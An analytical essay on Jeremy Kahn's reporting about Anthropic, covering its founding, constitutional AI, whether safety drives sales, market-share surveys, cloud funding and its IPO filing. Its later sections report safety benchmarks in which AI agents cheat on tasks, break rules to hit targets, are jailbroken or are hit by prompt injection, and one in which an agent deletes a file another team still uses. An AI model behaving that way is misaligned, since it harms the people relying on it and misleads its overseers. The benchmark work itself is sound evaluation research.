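# Jeremy Kahn's reporting on Anthropic, Dario Amodei and safety as a commercial strategy

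## Jeremy Kahn, Dario Amodei and the founding of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. It is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, and it competes with OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. They meant to give priority to AI safety, the effort to keep AI from posing serious risks to humanity. Within about five years the company had become a large supplier of AI to businesses, with Amazon and Google among its investors. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public.

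Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of the business magazine Fortune, has followed Anthropic through much of that time. He argues that the founders took up safety work for its own sake, and that it turned out to attract business customers. His argument relies on an account of why the founders left OpenAI that Amodei has not always told the same way.

### Kahn and *Mastering AI*

Kahn worked at Fortune in New York from 1997 to 2004. He was later managing editor of the New Republic, reported from New Delhi and spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining Fortune in 2019, according to his Fortune author page, *Jeremy Kahn*. He now works from London, where he is lead author of the newsletter Eye on AI and cohosts a weekly video podcast. He has covered AI since 2016 and published *Mastering AI*, a book for general readers, in July 2024.

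In the book's first chapter, Kahn argues that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, set off a race among the largest technology companies and well-funded start-ups. Within months, Microsoft committed another $10 billion to OpenAI, Google rushed to build its own chatbot, and Meta began giving powerful models away. Kahn thought this competition was pushing the industry toward a single system that could match or exceed people at almost any cognitive task. Amodei has since told the Council on Foreign Relations that, just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe and unsure it wanted to start a race. The delay gave up a commercial opening but did not prevent a race, because OpenAI started one.

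Kahn interviewed Amodei for the book, but he does not share all of Amodei's fears. In *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (2024), a newsletter summarizing the book, he called the chance of a superintelligent AI threatening humanity remote, though not nonexistent, and warned against letting that risk crowd out work on more immediate ones. When Fortune's editor-in-chief asked him at a 2024 book talk whether he trusted the industry's leaders, he answered, "No, and none of us should." He did not think they were bad people, but he said they run companies with profit motives and ask for regulation in general, then oppose each actual proposal. One of his examples was SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from large models. After the governor vetoed it, Kahn told the Alation podcast that it had been a reasonable step, although he would have preferred a federal law.

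### Leaving OpenAI

On July 10, 2023, on stage at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah, Kahn asked Amodei why he had left OpenAI, where he had helped create the language model GPT-2. The setting was friendly, with the session titled "How Anthropic is paving the way for responsible A.I." in Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech 2023* (2023).

Amodei replied that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers trained them with more compute (chips and data-center time). The second was that compute alone does not set a model's values, so developers also need alignment, the work of making a model act as its developers and users intend. The people who held both beliefs trusted each other and wanted to work together, so they started a company.

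Amodei hardly criticized OpenAI in his answer to Kahn. Fortune published the transcript that September as *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Its editors nevertheless introduced it as an account of Amodei's concerns with OpenAI and wrote that he had quit to build "a more trusted model". He did not give that reason in his answer, where he spoke of trust among the people who left.

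Kahn (2025) gave a sharper account in his later magazine profile of the company, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, writing that the founders broke away in part because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. He quotes nobody in support of this. The claim does not contradict the 2023 interview, where Amodei described what those who left had in common, not what they objected to. But it matters more to Kahn's argument than Amodei's description does, because Kahn goes on to call Anthropic's commercial success "profoundly ironic", and that success is ironic only if commerce was a large part of the quarrel.

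Amodei gave his fullest public answer in June 2026, and it offered a different reason for leaving OpenAI. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened. He said that he and OpenAI had disagreed about safety, but that people inside Anthropic disagree with him too, and that such disagreement "alone is not sufficient to leave". He said it was very hard to stay because he felt that he could not trust someone, that their professed values were not their real ones, and that they were not honest. He did not name anyone in that answer.

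Amodei mentioned trust in both of his accounts. In 2023 he described the trust among the people who left, and in 2026 a lack of trust elsewhere. Kahn attributed the break "in part" to a quarrel over commercial products, which leaves room for other causes. That quarrel may well have been real, but on Amodei's latest account it would not have been enough. This account is weaker evidence because he gave it when the two companies were direct rivals, and in the same answer he said that the market and public opinion would decide between them. Neither of Kahn's two pieces includes OpenAI's side of the break.

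The simpler version persists in Business Today, which reported Amodei's remarks to Chang but still attributed the exit to concerns about safety and governance. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google's AI lab DeepMind, told the writer Yascha Mounk that Anthropic began as a splinter group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough. He also pointed out that DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI in 2015 as a safer alternative to DeepMind. If each new lab was started by people who thought the previous one had fallen short, its founders' sincere intentions are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

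Fortune has also given two dates for the founding. The editors' introduction to the 2023 transcript gives 2021. Kahn's profile and *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, a same-day report of the interview by his colleague Oreskovic (2023), both give 2020. The most likely explanation is that some writers count from the departure and others from the start of the company. Chang's description of Anthropic in June 2026 as a five-year-old start-up fits 2021 better.

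### Constitutional AI

Anthropic uses a training method called constitutional AI to give its models values. Amodei explained it to Kahn in 2023 by contrasting it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots of the time. In that method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developer adds up the ratings and trains the model toward the preferred kind of answer. Amodei objected that the result is opaque, because a developer who is asked why the model answered as it did can only point to the average opinion of a thousand or so raters.

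Constitutional AI puts a written set of principles, the constitution, in the raters' place. As Amodei described the process:

1. The developers give the model the principles.
2. They ask it to complete a task, such as answering a question.
3. Another copy of the model checks the answer against the principles.
4. The developers use that critique to train the model toward answers that fit the principles better, and the loop begins again.

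People still have to choose the principles, though they don't have to rate the answers. Anthropic borrowed principles from a wide range of sources. In his 2025 profile, Kahn listed the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind had written in 2022 for its chatbot Sparrow (which he misnames Swallow). His list describes an older version of the constitution, which Anthropic replaced in January 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026).

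Kahn asked how constitutional AI differed from the hidden instructions that many companies were then adding before a user's question. Amodei compared such a prompt to giving someone an instruction, and constitutional AI to sending the model to school. A prompt is text given to the model before it answers, while training changes the model's parameters, so the effect remains when the instruction is gone.

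Kahn also raised a known flaw of human ratings. A refusal is harmless, so raters who are looking for harm may reward it, which trains the model to be useless. Amodei thought constitutional AI did better on questions that call for tact, and he showed the audience two examples. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, a model trained on human ratings gave a confused answer, while the constitutional model treated the question as a joke. Asked "why do you hate people?", the constitutional model explained why people get angry with one another and how to become less angry. Two examples that a company chose for a conference stage show very little, and neither tests a dangerous request.

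The better argument for the method is openness. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that it lets a developer go before Congress and state the principles behind a model. This has some value because outsiders can read and criticize a text in a way they cannot criticize an average of ratings. But outsiders can learn from the text only what Anthropic intends, not whether Claude complies. And because the checker in the third step is a copy of the model it checks, both could misinterpret a principle in the same way.

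### Short-, medium- and long-term risks

Amodei conceded part of this difficulty on stage, telling Kahn that a tester can ask a model a million questions and still miss the one that draws out something very dangerous. He had been urging governments to invest in the science of measuring such harms and to write rules for the technology as it would be in two years, because robust regulation takes about that long. He supported open-source models while they were small but worried about how anyone would keep much larger ones safe.

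Kahn then pressed him on a distinction that discussions of AI risk often blur. Malware, or a recipe for a deadly virus, is dangerous, but it is not what the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton or OpenAI's Sam Altman had in mind when they warned of existential risk. What did Amodei think of that? He sorted the risks by time:

- In the short term, bias and misinformation, which were already present.
- In the medium term, perhaps a couple of years out, very bad things that people could do with models that had become good at science, engineering and biology.
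- In the long term, models with agency, which act in the world as well as producing text and might become too autonomous to stop or control. Existential risk lay at the extreme end of this.

He added that nobody should "freak out", since the last of these was not going to happen tomorrow. Models soon began to act as agents, however. By December 2025 Kahn was describing an experiment in which Claude ran the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. Claude told staff to send payments to a nonexistent account and stocked up on tungsten cubes, which is still far from a loss of control over AI.

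At the end of the 2023 interview, Kahn asked whether Amodei was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Kahn had asked about the technology's overall impact, and Amodei did not say what going wrong would mean, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. His estimate has stayed similar since then. The summary published with the transcript of Chang's interview gives a 10% to 25% chance of civilizational collapse, along with his view that Anthropic does more to lower that chance than to raise it. He denies being a "doomer", and in Kahn's profile he expects AI to help cure many diseases and speed up economic growth considerably.

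Either number is far above the "remote" chance that Kahn allowed in 2024, though Kahn was speaking of a narrower danger.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on his personal blog. Most coverage focused on its warnings. The next day, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that Amodei had been giving the same warnings for years: AI could help people build biological weapons, escape human control, destroy jobs and concentrate wealth and power. The essay used starker language in places and shortened some timelines. Amodei now expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, and repeated his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within one to five years.

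Kahn thought Amodei had been largely right about when certain capabilities would arrive but less reliable in predicting their effects. Early in 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within months. That proved largely true at Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%.

Kahn also read the essay as "a novella-length marketing message" as much as a prophecy and a call to action. His evidence was that Amodei often named Claude's constitution as a safeguard, whether against bioterrorism or a model escaping control, when the constitution also helps set Claude apart from its competitors. Kahn did not accuse Amodei of insincerity, and the evidence would not support the charge, because someone who believed the constitution worked would mention it just as often.

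The remedies were the more newsworthy part, in Kahn's judgment, because they were specific. He picked out four.

Amodei wrote that the wealthy have an obligation to help society through the economic upheaval. He said Anthropic's cofounders had committed to give away 80% of their wealth and employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company was matching. He wanted AI companies to steer their business customers toward doing more with the same number of people rather than the same work with fewer. He asked employers to find new roles for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and suggested that in a much richer world companies might keep paying people who no longer produce economic value in the usual sense. He also called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make. He argued that billionaires should support a well-designed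 tax because otherwise they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Kahn noted a problem with taxing AI profits, which is that Anthropic and most companies like it were still losing a great deal of money.

Some of this was close to Kahn's own proposals. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he called for guardrails that would push companies toward AI that complements workers, and for a "robot tax" on firms that increase sales and profits while automating and cutting staff. Kahn's tax would have changed the incentive to replace people, while Amodei's would share out the gains afterward. The two differed more on the size of the problem. At the 2024 book talk, Kahn had called mass unemployment "a complete red herring", a view he did not repeat when he wrote about the essay.

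Amodei later made much the same complaint about the coverage as Kahn had. He told Chang that he had talked about solutions from the beginning, and that people cut his remarks down to the three seconds about doom. By then his solutions included a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. He was a little skeptical of retraining programs. He also said that Anthropic pushes customers to do more with the same resources "when we can".

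That qualification matters because only the tax, of the four remedies, would bind anyone. The cofounders' pledge depends on seven people keeping their word, and the appeal to employers depends on their goodwill. On steering customers away from job cuts, Amodei admits in a passage Kahn quotes that any competitive AI company will also have to serve some of the demand for cost savings.

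## How safety became a selling point

Amodei told Kahn for the December 2025 profile that when the founders started Anthropic, they "didn't have any idea about how we would make money". By that time, the company had more than 300,000 business and institutional customers, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in twelve months. Kahn attributes part of this growth to the company's safety research.

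### From research to sales

Anthropic's researchers work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. Other teams try to stop people from misusing Claude. In Kahn's account, these efforts make Claude more predictable and harder to abuse, which leads cautious buyers, especially in finance and health care, to prefer it to its rivals. Amodei calls the overlap between safety work and commercial appeal "synergies" and says that businesses "value trust and reliability".

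Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, described to Kahn how the company tries to prevent misuse. It removes some material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from Claude's training data. Separate AI models screen users' requests to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and check Claude's answers against its constitution. Staff called red-teamers attack the system to find weaknesses for Orr's teams to fix. Another group investigates suspicious users and has caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure networks in Vietnam and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at US companies.

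A bank has little commercial reason to pay for much of Anthropic's safety work. As a customer, it gains from a model that keeps company secrets and follows instructions, but almost nothing from one that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Kahn lists leaked secrets, bioweapon instructions and hate speech together as outputs that many customers think are harder to get from Claude. Only some of these safeguards protect the buyer, so sales may reward those and leave the rest to depend on the founders' convictions.

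Kahn's most direct evidence that buyers care about safety comes from Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce. Johnston told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it toward a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than competing models. This fits the argument, but it is secondhand, since Johnston was describing other companies' impressions. Kahn names no bank or hospital that chose Claude for its safety.

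### Businesses and consumers

Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives. He told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to end up making money from users' attention through advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive. He thinks this leads to "AI slop" and to chatbots designed as "AI girlfriends". He didn't object to such products in principle, but he wasn't sure the incentives would lead companies to make them in a good way. Amodei named no company, but Kahn adds that OpenAI, whose products had 800 million weekly users, had made controversial moves toward both kinds of product.

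The argument is plausible for addiction, because an employer that pays for Claude wants finished work and has no reason to want its staff chatting with a model for hours. But employers also want things that worry Amodei, such as job cuts, and Anthropic serves some of that demand.

OpenAI does not always put advertising first. In *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business*, a companion newsletter published the same day as the profile, Kahn (2025) reported that Sam Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI over competition from Google and others, and was delaying projects, including a planned rollout of advertising, to improve ChatGPT. The two companies' markets also overlap more than the contrast suggests. OpenAI says it has a million business customers, and Claude has tens of millions of individual users, although Anthropic says most of them use it for work.

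### Who leads the business market

Kahn relied on three sets of figures to show that Anthropic had pulled ahead.

The best-known estimate of market share comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025). It surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups that were building AI applications, and put Anthropic's share of use at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. OpenAI had held 50% at the end of 2023. The shares measure how much of their AI work respondents ran on each company's models, weighted by the scale of their applications, and do not measure spending. Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic. Kahn reported that OpenAI disputes the result because of that investment and the small sample.

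The newsletter also cites estimates by the bank HSBC, which put Anthropic's share of spending at 40%, OpenAI's at 29% and Google's at 22%. The complaint about Menlo's investment doesn't apply to these figures, but they are still an outside analyst's estimates, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was then publishing full accounts.

The third set is revenue from the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use their models. According to data the two companies gave investors in the summer of 2025, Anthropic took in $3.1 billion this way and OpenAI $2.9 billion. Anthropic's lead of about 7% excludes subscriptions, such as those companies buy so their staff can use ChatGPT. Some of Anthropic's API revenue comes from start-ups that sell coding tools. Kahn notes that one of them, the maker of Cursor, relies heavily on Claude.

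Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, later found the opposite order, with OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Its survey of executives at 100 large companies, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found that 78% of the companies were using OpenAI's models in production and 44% were using Anthropic's. OpenAI also received about 56% of the companies' spending on models, nearly twice HSBC's figure.

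Different samples probably explain part of the gap. Menlo included start-ups, while Wang and colleagues left them out, even the coding start-ups that buy much of Claude's output. Wang and colleagues also did not choose their respondents at random, and they warn that the sample may lean toward companies that are ahead in adopting AI. Anthropic's growth is much better established than its lead, because both surveys found it gaining quickly. Wang and colleagues measured a larger gain for it since May 2025 than for any other frontier lab.

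### Safety or performance?

These figures don't explain the growth, and Kahn offers a reason other than safety in his profile. He writes that Claude has been winning enterprise customers "largely because it performs better than rivals at ...", above all coding. Most of the customers he interviewed support this explanation. The design software company Figma chose Claude for a product that turns typed instructions into working apps because its code was "consistently impressive", and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. IBM wanted a model that could handle COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for tasks in Excel and PowerPoint because it did them better. The drug company Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at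 least 12 weeks to 10 to 15 minutes.

Distribution helped as well. Amazon built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, where many companies already keep their data.

Menlo Ventures attributes Anthropic's rise to coding, to a training method that works well where a computer can check the answer, and to the company's early lead in training models to use tools. It does not include safety among the causes. It puts Claude's share of the code generation market at 42%, twice OpenAI's. It also found that only 11% of respondents had switched vendors in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. It concluded that performance drove their decisions.

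Some older survey evidence supports Kahn. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, quotes Menlo's report from the previous year, in which companies most often gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model (46%), just ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). But "security and safety" could cover the protection of a company's data as well as the behavior of a model. Menlo also reported in the same passage that Anthropic's market share had doubled to 24% as some companies moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the state of the art, an explanation based on performance.

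Anthropic's executives treat reliability as a form of safety. Kate Jensen, who heads the company's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. She asked, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That is a fair description of alignment, but it is also what most buyers mean by quality. If every improvement in reliability counts as safety, the claim that safety sells is true almost by definition, and it no longer explains why Anthropic did better than a rival that just built a good product.

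A better test would hold quality constant by offering buyers models with the same coding scores and prices but different safety records, then asking how much extra they would pay for the safer one. Researchers could also compare industries. If Kahn is right, Anthropic's share should be unusually high in banking and health care, and customers there should be slower to leave when a rival catches up at coding. Rivals did catch up briefly in late 2025, when new models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some coding tests, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks, too soon for anyone to learn much from the episode.

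No survey published in 2026 appears to have made such a comparison. Wang and colleagues came fairly close by asking large companies to explain their choices. Those that used Claude for software development and data analysis consistently cited its rapid gains in capability. Trust mattered to the executives, but it had risen for frontier labs in general, including OpenAI, so it can't explain why a company would prefer Anthropic. The sample had about 15 financial companies and 10 in health care, too few for a useful comparison between industries. 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models, so many buyers of Claude had not rejected its competitors.

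Market data alone will not distinguish customers who buy a model for its security from those who buy it for its capability while the same model leads on both. When the security company F5 (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to its monthly rankings in August, the model immediately ranked first for both security and capability.

A reputation for safety probably helped Claude overcome the objections of cautious buyers, and its performance, mostly at coding, then accounted for most of the spending. The evidence supports this, but not the stronger claim in Kahn's heading for this part of his profile, "safety leads to sales". Kahn comes closer to this view in his newsletter, where he calls coding "clearly one reason" and safety "part of the answer".

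Competitors' models were considerably cheaper than Claude when Kahn wrote, and some Chinese companies were giving strong coding models away. He thought most enterprises would pay more for even slightly better accuracy, but that this could change as the gap between models narrowed. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told him that IBM's coding tool would not have been good enough without Claude, but would probably have "miss[ed] the mark on price" if built on Claude alone. If customers keep paying Anthropic's prices after rivals match its performance, safety will be a more convincing explanation for their choice than it is now.

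### Safety benchmarks

After reporting what Salesforce's customers felt about Claude's security, Kahn adds in parentheses that public safety benchmarks run by independent organizations "bear this out", but he doesn't name any of the benchmarks. Tests published since then measure several different things, and Claude does not lead on all of them.

The result closest in time to the profile strongly favors Amodei. Researchers at McGill University built ODCV-Bench, 40 scenarios in which an AI agent has to meet a performance target and can do so by breaking an ethical or safety rule. A business would want to know how an agent behaves in such situations before giving it a sales target. According to Intelligibberish's *Gemini Leads AI Models in Violating Safety Constraints* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before the profile, had the lowest violation rate of the 12 models tested, at 1.3%.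 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest, at 71.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was at 11.4%.

Claude shares the lead in resistance to misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the testers tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

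Other tests look at cheating, where an agent reaches its goal by a route the task does not allow. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with set limits and counted how often they went outside them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested did so some of the time and that, when asked, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs of each model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time and three OpenAI models 11.4% to 14.1%. With that many runs, chance could easily account for the gap between 9.1% and 11.4%.

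AISI also found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and concluded that how developers train a model has a large influence on cheating. This matters for Kahn's argument because it suggests that safe conduct and capability can vary independently, which would let buyers choose between them.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched it in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies whatever is scoring its work without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gave each model 25 ordinary tasks and recorded how often it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still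 using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and three more OpenAI models came next. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 4.1% each, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margin of error is wide, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Google's best model at 8.0%, so a buyer can't rely on the company's name alone.

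Faisal also reports on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Kahn describes Amodei musing about this and other security problems, and a bank whose agents read outside documents would worry about prompt injection more than about bioweapons. Google's newest models had some of the strongest results against it.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that it was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models.

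These rankings can change within months. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in mid-2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. By November, OpenAI's next generation of models had the best scores on Gray Swan's test. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

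Kahn's parenthetical remark was reasonable for December 2025. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI are both in the leading group, and OpenAI's agents cheat least. This also counts against the strong form of Amodei's point about incentives, since OpenAI has by far the larger consumer business.

### Anthropic's engineers and the 90% forecast

Kahn had exclusive access to the Amodeis for the profile, and much of it relays what Anthropic's executives told him. He was more skeptical in the newsletter he published the same day, where he used the company's own research to question its chief executive.

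Early in 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. He later said he had never meant that humans would stop checking it, and by October he was saying that AI touched "70, 80, 90% of code" at Anthropic. Kahn compared these statements with a study of 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, which the company let him see before publication. The study combined interviews with data on how the staff used Claude.

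The engineers reported using Claude for about 60% of their work tasks. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, because they still felt they had to check the results. They used Claude mostly to find bugs and understand existing code, and much less for high-level design. They tended to hand over jobs that were simple, boring or easy to verify, or "where code quality isn't critical". Kahn called this "a somewhat damning assessment of Claude's current abilities".

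He also reported findings that favored Claude. The engineers said that about 27% of the work they were doing with it, such as small fixes and dashboards, would not otherwise have been done. Some were glad to take on a wider range of tasks, while others feared losing their skills. One who had been programming for 25 years called it "the end of an era for me".

Kahn asked Anthropic whether the study contradicted Amodei. A spokesperson replied that the sample was small and did not represent engineers across the company. Anthropic added that the study had no separate category for writing code, and that the engineers had understood "fully delegate" in different ways.

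The forecast and the study could both be right, because Claude could draft 90% of the code while engineers checked nearly all of it. The profile states, without giving a source, that Claude does draft about 90% of Anthropic's code and that human developers check and edit it. The study weakens the sales argument more than it weakens the forecast. Jensen had told Kahn that customers trust Claude to do what they ask, yet the people who knew it best would let it do only a small part of their work without checking it.

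Kahn gave Anthropic credit for publishing results that might contradict its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The results were not a full test of Amodei's forecast, because they came only from Anthropic's staff and the forecast covered enterprises in general.

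## Money from Amazon and Google, and what it obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic had nothing to sell for roughly its first two years, and its founders already believed that the best models would be very expensive. In 2020, while still at OpenAI, Amodei helped formulate the scaling laws, which Kahn describes as the observation that a larger model, trained on more data with more computing power, performs predictably better. A company that believes this and wants to do safety research on the most capable models has to keep buying compute. Amazon and Google supplied Anthropic with much of its compute and much of the money to buy it.

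### How the cloud deals work

In these deals, the cloud company buys a stake in Anthropic, Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the cloud company's chips, and the cloud company sells access to Claude to its own customers. Some of the investment therefore returns to the investor as payment for compute.

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion. By December 2025, according to Kahn's profile, it had committed $8 billion. It had also built Project Rainier, a network of data centers for Anthropic's use. One site, in rural Indiana, cost $11 billion and houses about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Anthropic expected to have more than a million of these chips by the end of 2025.

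Google had invested $3 billion by then, and in October 2025 Anthropic said it would start using a million of Google's AI chips as well. Google also makes Gemini, a direct competitor to Claude. Amodei acknowledged to Kahn that this relationship "is a little different" from the one with Amazon, but said "coopetition" was very common in the industry and "we've been able to make it work". Google has reasons to cooperate, since it earns money from Claude's growth as both a shareholder and a supplier. A chip shortage would test the relationship more, because Google would have to choose between Anthropic's models and its own.

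In 2026, Amazon's commitment to Anthropic rose to as much as $33 billion, part of it conditional on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's reconstruction of the company's finances. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than three times as much, $110 billion, on Amazon's data centers. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders. These companies gain if Anthropic's shares rise, but they collect their compute fees either way.

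In the summer of 2025, Wired published a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Persian Gulf states, though he was reluctant to take it. He wrote that "no bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Kahn uses the message to show how hard it is for Anthropic to keep its culture as it grows. The message is also the profile's clearest example of Amodei setting aside a principle because the company needed capital.

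### Forecasts and results

When Kahn wrote about Anthropic in December 2025, the company was growing fast and spending cautiously by the standards of its industry. Its run rate (annual revenue projected from the most recent month or quarter) was heading for nearly $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. It was on course to spend $2.8 billion more than it took in during 2025, but it expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. Amodei called his rivals' data center announcements "kind of frothy" and asked, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?"

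Within a year, revenue had far exceeded the forecasts, and so had Anthropic's own compute commitments.

| | Kahn's profile, December 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $183 billion | $380 billion in February 2026, $965 billion in May, $1.5 trillion in November |
| Revenue in 2026 | As much as $26 billion | About $33 billion in the first nine months |
| Break-even | 2028 | $3.9 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026, with a small operating loss |
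| Compute | $78 billion through 2028, in an optimistic scenario | At least $475 billion in commitments, over varying periods |

The nine-month revenue figure is the sum of $16.3 billion for the first half and $16.8 billion for the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the filing, includes the third-quarter number. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. It had told investors to expect $70 billion in 2028.

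Amodei also told Kahn that "maybe even the most likely world" was one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, largely because of its early focus on enterprise customers, but described the lead as possibly fleeting. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when its revenue grew 45% after more than doubling in the quarter before. The S-1 does not show whether Amodei was right about revenue, because it gives revenue figures only for Anthropic.

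Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, above the expected range. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion or more in the reports Kahn had cited in October. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then exercised their option on 147 million more shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that this brought the total to 1.127 billion shares. At the offering price, that comes to about $93.5 billion.

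### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's S-1, published on October 26, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the six months to June 30, 2026. The loss made headlines, as in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, but most of it involved no cash.

Changes in the fair value of financing instruments account for $72.4 billion of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that these were notes whose value rose with Anthropic's stock. Investors buy notes that convert into shares. When the shares gain value, so does what the company owes the noteholders, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, so the loss mostly reflects its success in raising money. The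 same rise increased the profits that Amazon and Google reported on their stakes.

The other $8.3 billion includes Anthropic's operating loss, which Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, puts at a little over $700 million. Anthropic earned more than that, $1.1 billion, in interest on its cash. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because it took in more cash than it spent, but by ordinary accounting its operations still made a small loss.

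### Compute bills and customers who can leave

Kahn wrote about the S-1 twice in two days. His newsletter, *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026), starts with the good news. By June, Anthropic had revenue of more than two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute, a ratio that had improved by 50% in one quarter. Its adjusted operating margin was 19%, although that excludes employees' stock, noncash charitable gifts and the copyright settlement with book authors.

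Kahn's figure of $5.6 billion for compute spending in the six months to June needs correcting, as it probably covers the second quarter alone. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost 55% of first-half revenue, or about $9 billion. Judging by the growth rate Mowshowitz gives, second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. That is roughly twice $5.6 billion, which almost exactly matches Kahn's two-to-one ratio of revenue to compute spending.

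Kahn then adds up what Anthropic has agreed to spend, which he calls "crazy amounts".

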